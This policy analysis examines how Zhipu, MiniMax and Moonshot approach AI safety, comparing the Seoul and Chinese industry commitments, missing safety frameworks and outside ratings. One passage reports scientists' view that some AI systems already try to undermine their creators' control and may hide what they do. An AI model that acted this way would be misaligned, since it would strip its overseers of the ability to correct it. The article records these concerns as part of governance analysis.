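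Yan's thinking on reliability resembles Yang's. Turing Post describes Yan's three stages of AI, in which the models of 2023 to 2026 make errors 20 to 30% of the time and the next stage reduces that to about 3%. He treats this as the point at which AI steadily outperforms the average person. The improvement would prevent much everyday harm, but a 3% error rate is less reassuring for agents, which work through many steps by themselves. If the rate applied to each step and the errors were independent, an agent would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

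MiniMax may have done safety work that Yan saw no reason to mention in a trade conference keynote. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* credits two MiniMax employees, Peng Tao and Shen Juncheng, alongside people from Tencent, ZTE and several universities. The company therefore took some part in policy discussions, but the credits don't show what the two contributed or whether MiniMax agreed with the result.

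MiniMax's more immediate safety problem was Talkie, its companion app. People downloaded it 17 million times in the first eight months of 2024, and at its peak it had 11 million monthly users in the United States. The obvious worries are about a lonely user who comes to depend on a character, or a child who tells one about wanting to die. Yan has said that AGI must serve ordinary people, "including the elderly and children", but that statement doesn't cover how to protect children. Turing Post also says that Talkie's heavy use feeds back into improving the models. If so, MiniMax has to be careful about what it counts as an improvement, because a character that keeps people talking may not be good for them.

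Yang had also discussed this kind of product, telling Overseas Unicorn that an AI product's long-term value depends on how much personal information people are willing to give it, and that user and AI should ideally become friends. He disliked the idea of adding features just to extract information, and thought that assigning everyone a lifelong AI partner went somewhat against human nature. He discussed trust mainly as something a product has to win, and said little about a company's duties to the people who trust it.

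Some of the pressure on Talkie came from outside. It was temporarily removed from the American App Store amid concern about Chinese-owned AI, which is more about politics than harm to users. In December 2025 Chinese regulators announced stricter oversight of chatbots, partly to prevent content about suicide and gambling. Such rules can make a companion app safer, but nobody could use them to determine whether a much more capable model had the right goals.

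### A separate task, or part of making better models?

The Beijing signatories differed from Yang and Yan on when safety work should be done. The signatories wanted developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests or even mathematical proofs, that a model would not cross the red lines, and they wanted the methods ready before there was a serious risk of a model crossing one. They treated safety as a separate task that had to come before AGI. Yang and Yan mostly talked as if safety would come with better data, fewer errors and well-designed products.

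Zhang signed the Beijing statement, but he also told Fang that a company can no longer perfect its algorithm before thinking about delivery. Zhipu does its research while it releases products, so that users can find faults and help fix them.

There is a good case for working this way. Many chatbot harms are plain mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose, and better models make fewer of them. Users also find problems that no laboratory would think to test for. But learning from users only works if they notice the failure and the damage is small enough to repair. That is true of a buggy video game, but users won't notice the failure if a model hides what it is doing, and the damage would be too great to repair if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon. The scientists at another IDAIS dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, thought the problem of models escaping notice had already arrived.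 They wrote that some existing AI systems show both the ability and the inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

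## The pledges they signed and what they published afterwards

The red lines that Zhang Peng signed in Beijing in March 2024 placed no obligation on Zhipu. On 21 May, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that Zhipu and fifteen other companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. These are voluntary, but they go further than anything the three founders said in interviews. They also had a deadline, so outsiders can check whether the companies kept them.

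### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four work as a sequence:

1. The company assesses the severe risks of its models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning the points at which a risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are.
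3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, where nothing brings the risk back down, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the other four paragraphs, signatories agree to keep improving their methods, give named people responsibility and resources for this work, report publicly on progress, and explain how outsiders are involved. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal trade secrets, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their own governments. They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they handle severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

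The promise to stop is the strongest part of the pledge. The UK government put it near the top of its press release and pointed out that companies from China had made it, though Zhipu was the only one at that stage. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed one. Until a company publishes its thresholds, nobody outside knows what would make it stop, so most of the pledge's force depends on the framework.

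The wording also fits some companies better than others. Protecting unreleased weights does little for a developer that plans to publish them, and Zhipu and MiniMax would have to make any decision to stop before release, because published weights can't be recalled. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company a few months behind could argue that it has never applied to their models.

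### The six AIIA commitments

The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, drafted it and released it in December 2024. An English version is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Signatories make six commitments:

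- **Safety teams.** They name a leader for AI safety and security, define "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk from development to deployment, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.
- **Model testing.** They red-team each model before releasing or updating it, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. With large models they concentrate on reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
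- **Data security.** They guard against data poisoning, where someone plants bad material in the training data, and they encrypt customers' data and restrict access to it.
- **Infrastructure security.** They test their hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare a plan for incidents.
- **Transparency.** They disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
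- **Frontier research.** They study problems such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

The commitments on data and infrastructure fit the Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both security and safety, though they would be odd in a Western document about catastrophic risk. They also suit Zhipu commercially, because its institutional customers would want most of them anyway.

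### Who signed, and when

| Company | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 21 May 2024, among the first 16 | December 2024, among the first 17 |
| MiniMax | Added 7 February 2025 | December 2024, among the first 17, as Shanghai Xiyu Technology |
| Moonshot | Not a signatory as of December 2025 | Not among the first 17; later status unknown |

MiniMax joined the Seoul list very late. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the update added MiniMax, 01.AI (another Chinese startup), Nvidia and the American company Magic. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February, so MiniMax signed about three days before its framework was due. It may have had a draft ready, or it may have wanted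 to be listed before the summit.

Moonshot was not among the twenty companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments by December 2025, which were the original sixteen and the four from February. The Chinese list had grown to 22 signatories by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The report doesn't name the five newcomers, so Moonshot could be one of them.

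It is also unclear why Moonshot didn't sign in 2024. Size is a poor explanation, since 01.AI signed both pledges. Yang had at least thought about AI safety. Concordia AI reports that at a Beijing conference in June 2024 he mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". The organisers of the Seoul pledge approached Chinese companies before the summit, but it isn't public which ones. Not signing is weak evidence about how carefully a company works, but it does mean that Moonshot made no promise that could be checked.

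### How closely the texts match

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points to shared promises on red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and internal safety structures, and to wording that is sometimes identical. He also sees a pattern in which China puts out its own version of an idea before accepting the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

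There is a strong case that one document borrowed from the other. Both promise to use AI against the great problems facing the world or society, which two teams drafting separately would not necessarily have included. Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text around the time of the Paris summit, and two did so ten days after his article appeared.

The AIIA text's omissions matter more for this comparison. It has no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to stop. The nearest equivalent is a "risk baseline", but signatories don't have to say what happens when a model falls below it. They also don't have to publish a framework and, as Concordia AI noted, there is no timeline. However, the AIIA text isn't limited to the most advanced models, so a signatory whose models are slightly behind is still covered. Unlike the Seoul text, it also mentions open-source releases,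 an important subject for companies that publish their weights, but it requires only "appropriate safety measures" for such releases.

Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy and was still dealing with the after-effects of its crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, though thresholds can't have been off limits for long. In February 2025 a new Chinese coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

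He also argues that the AIIA pledge matters because the state backs it. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials drafted recommendations and an industry pledge that later contributed to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a voluntary promise to become law has a good reason to start complying early. The pledge is also weaker evidence of what companies believe, because the ministry wants them to sign and refusing might be awkward.

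State backing may also push safety work towards what the state already checks. Ten of the 17 first signatories had input into national safety standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, checks among other things whether a model identifies public artwork as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". A company could put a lot of effort into such tests without learning whether its model would help somebody build a weapon.

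### The missing frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhipu was then ten months past the deadline. A separate, undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Zhipu and MiniMax among six signatories with no published framework, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

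None of the three Chinese signatories had kept this promise. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported the same finding that October. Three companies from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates had not kept it either.

Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day as MiniMax and both have frameworks, so its late start doesn't easily explain why it lacks one. Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks without being leaders of the field, which weakens the argument that the pledge covers only the most advanced models. A Chinese organisation can evidently publish one too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, released a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

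In a November 2025 summary sheet, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, marked Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But METR's count a month later doesn't include it, and by July 2026 the institute had concluded that Zhipu had no published framework. The institute relies partly on a questionnaire that companies fill in, and Zhipu may have described an internal document as a published one. The later finding is more reliable because it rests on evidence up to 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. MiniMax has had no comparable check since METR's.

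By METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development, so several companies nominally met the deadline but left out the hardest part. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Outsiders could notice those changes because the companies had put their pledges in writing, whereas nobody outside Zhipu would know if it had changed its mind about when it would stop.

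The governments that collected the signatures have little power to enforce the pledge. In July 2025 a member of the British parliament asked how ministers would make companies honour it. Clark (2025), answering for the technology department in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the department expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She added that the government's AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers, but she mentioned no penalty.

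### What companies told the alliance

The Chinese pledge had no deadline, but CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under its six commitments in July 2025. They described how they organise their safety teams, where they set risk baselines, how they red-team and how they respond to emergencies. CAICT does not name the 18 companies in its report, although AIIA has a website for the disclosures. Only 17 companies signed at the start, so at least one of the 18 was not an original signatory, and Zhipu and MiniMax may not have been in the group.

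The 18 companies gave 43 examples of their practices, an average of only about 2.4 each, or fewer than one for every two commitments. CAICT also wrote that future testing could help ensure the disclosures are true, which suggests nobody had yet checked them systematically. Even so, this was a public step within eight months, while no Chinese signatory of the Seoul pledge had produced a framework in a longer time.

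On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released an expanded text under the CnAISDA name. Elmgren and colleagues called this a "second round of commitments" and found it notable that DeepSeek, which had signed the first, was absent. A reader commenting under their article called this account highly misleading. The reader argued that the new text was only a follow-up work plan, which companies naturally hadn't signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

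The document, reprinted in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), supports each side on a different point. It reads like a pledge, with none of the tasks or dates a work plan would have. Members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" its seven commitments, most of them copied almost word for word from December. But the announcement doesn't list any company signatories, and CAICT's January 2026 report gives a signature count only for the older AIIA text. DeepSeek's absence therefore means little, and there is no basis for crediting Zhipu or MiniMax with a third pledge.

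The July version adds a seventh commitment, which promises international cooperation. It also extends the sixth to include preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, which brings it closer to the Seoul commitments. But it drops the December version's mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. This weakens its coverage of AI escaping control, the danger that worried the scientists whose statements Zhang and Tang had signed.

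CAICT has also run its own tests. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models, four from Zhipu's GLM series, nine from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Neither MiniMax nor Moonshot took part. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which presumably leaves two as high. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, so they reveal little about any one company. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* adds that the 15 were open-source coding models, so the ratings don't cover everything a general chatbot might do.

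### Outside ratings

Zhipu, listed as Z.ai, is the only one of the three companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, which scores leading developers about twice a year. The grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with Anthropic, the top scorer, included for comparison. An A is worth 4.0 points.

| Area | Zhipu, December 2025 | Zhipu, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
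|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | C- | D | B+ |

For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. The experts graded against fixed standards, but each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the area grades.

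Zhipu's fall from 1.12 to 0.88 may not mean that its practices got worse, since the scoring relies so much on judgement and the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two scores. The F for risk assessment is harder to dismiss, because that area covers tests a company has run on its current models, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

The reviewers found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. They criticised it for having no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, and called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". They gave Alibaba and DeepSeek identical advice, including that phrase, so the criticism is about how Chinese companies approach the problem more than about Zhipu in particular.

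A company can also get a poor grade for disclosing little. The institute acknowledges that it can't always distinguish this from doing little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The grades also partly reflect the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe, which a careful company might reasonably refuse to do. In July 2025 Zhipu was one of three companies out of seven to answer the Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. In 2026 it was the only Chinese company to reply.

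The institute left MiniMax and Moonshot out of the 2026 index, but this was not a judgement on their safety. It chose companies partly from model rankings in April 2026.

Some of the more concrete steps in 2026 had no visible connection to either pledge. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A staged release can give a developer time to find dangerous uses before it releases the weights, though it can also simply protect sales. In October, Concordia AI reported curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. A published threshold for hacking ability would let outsiders judge whether such curbs go far enough.
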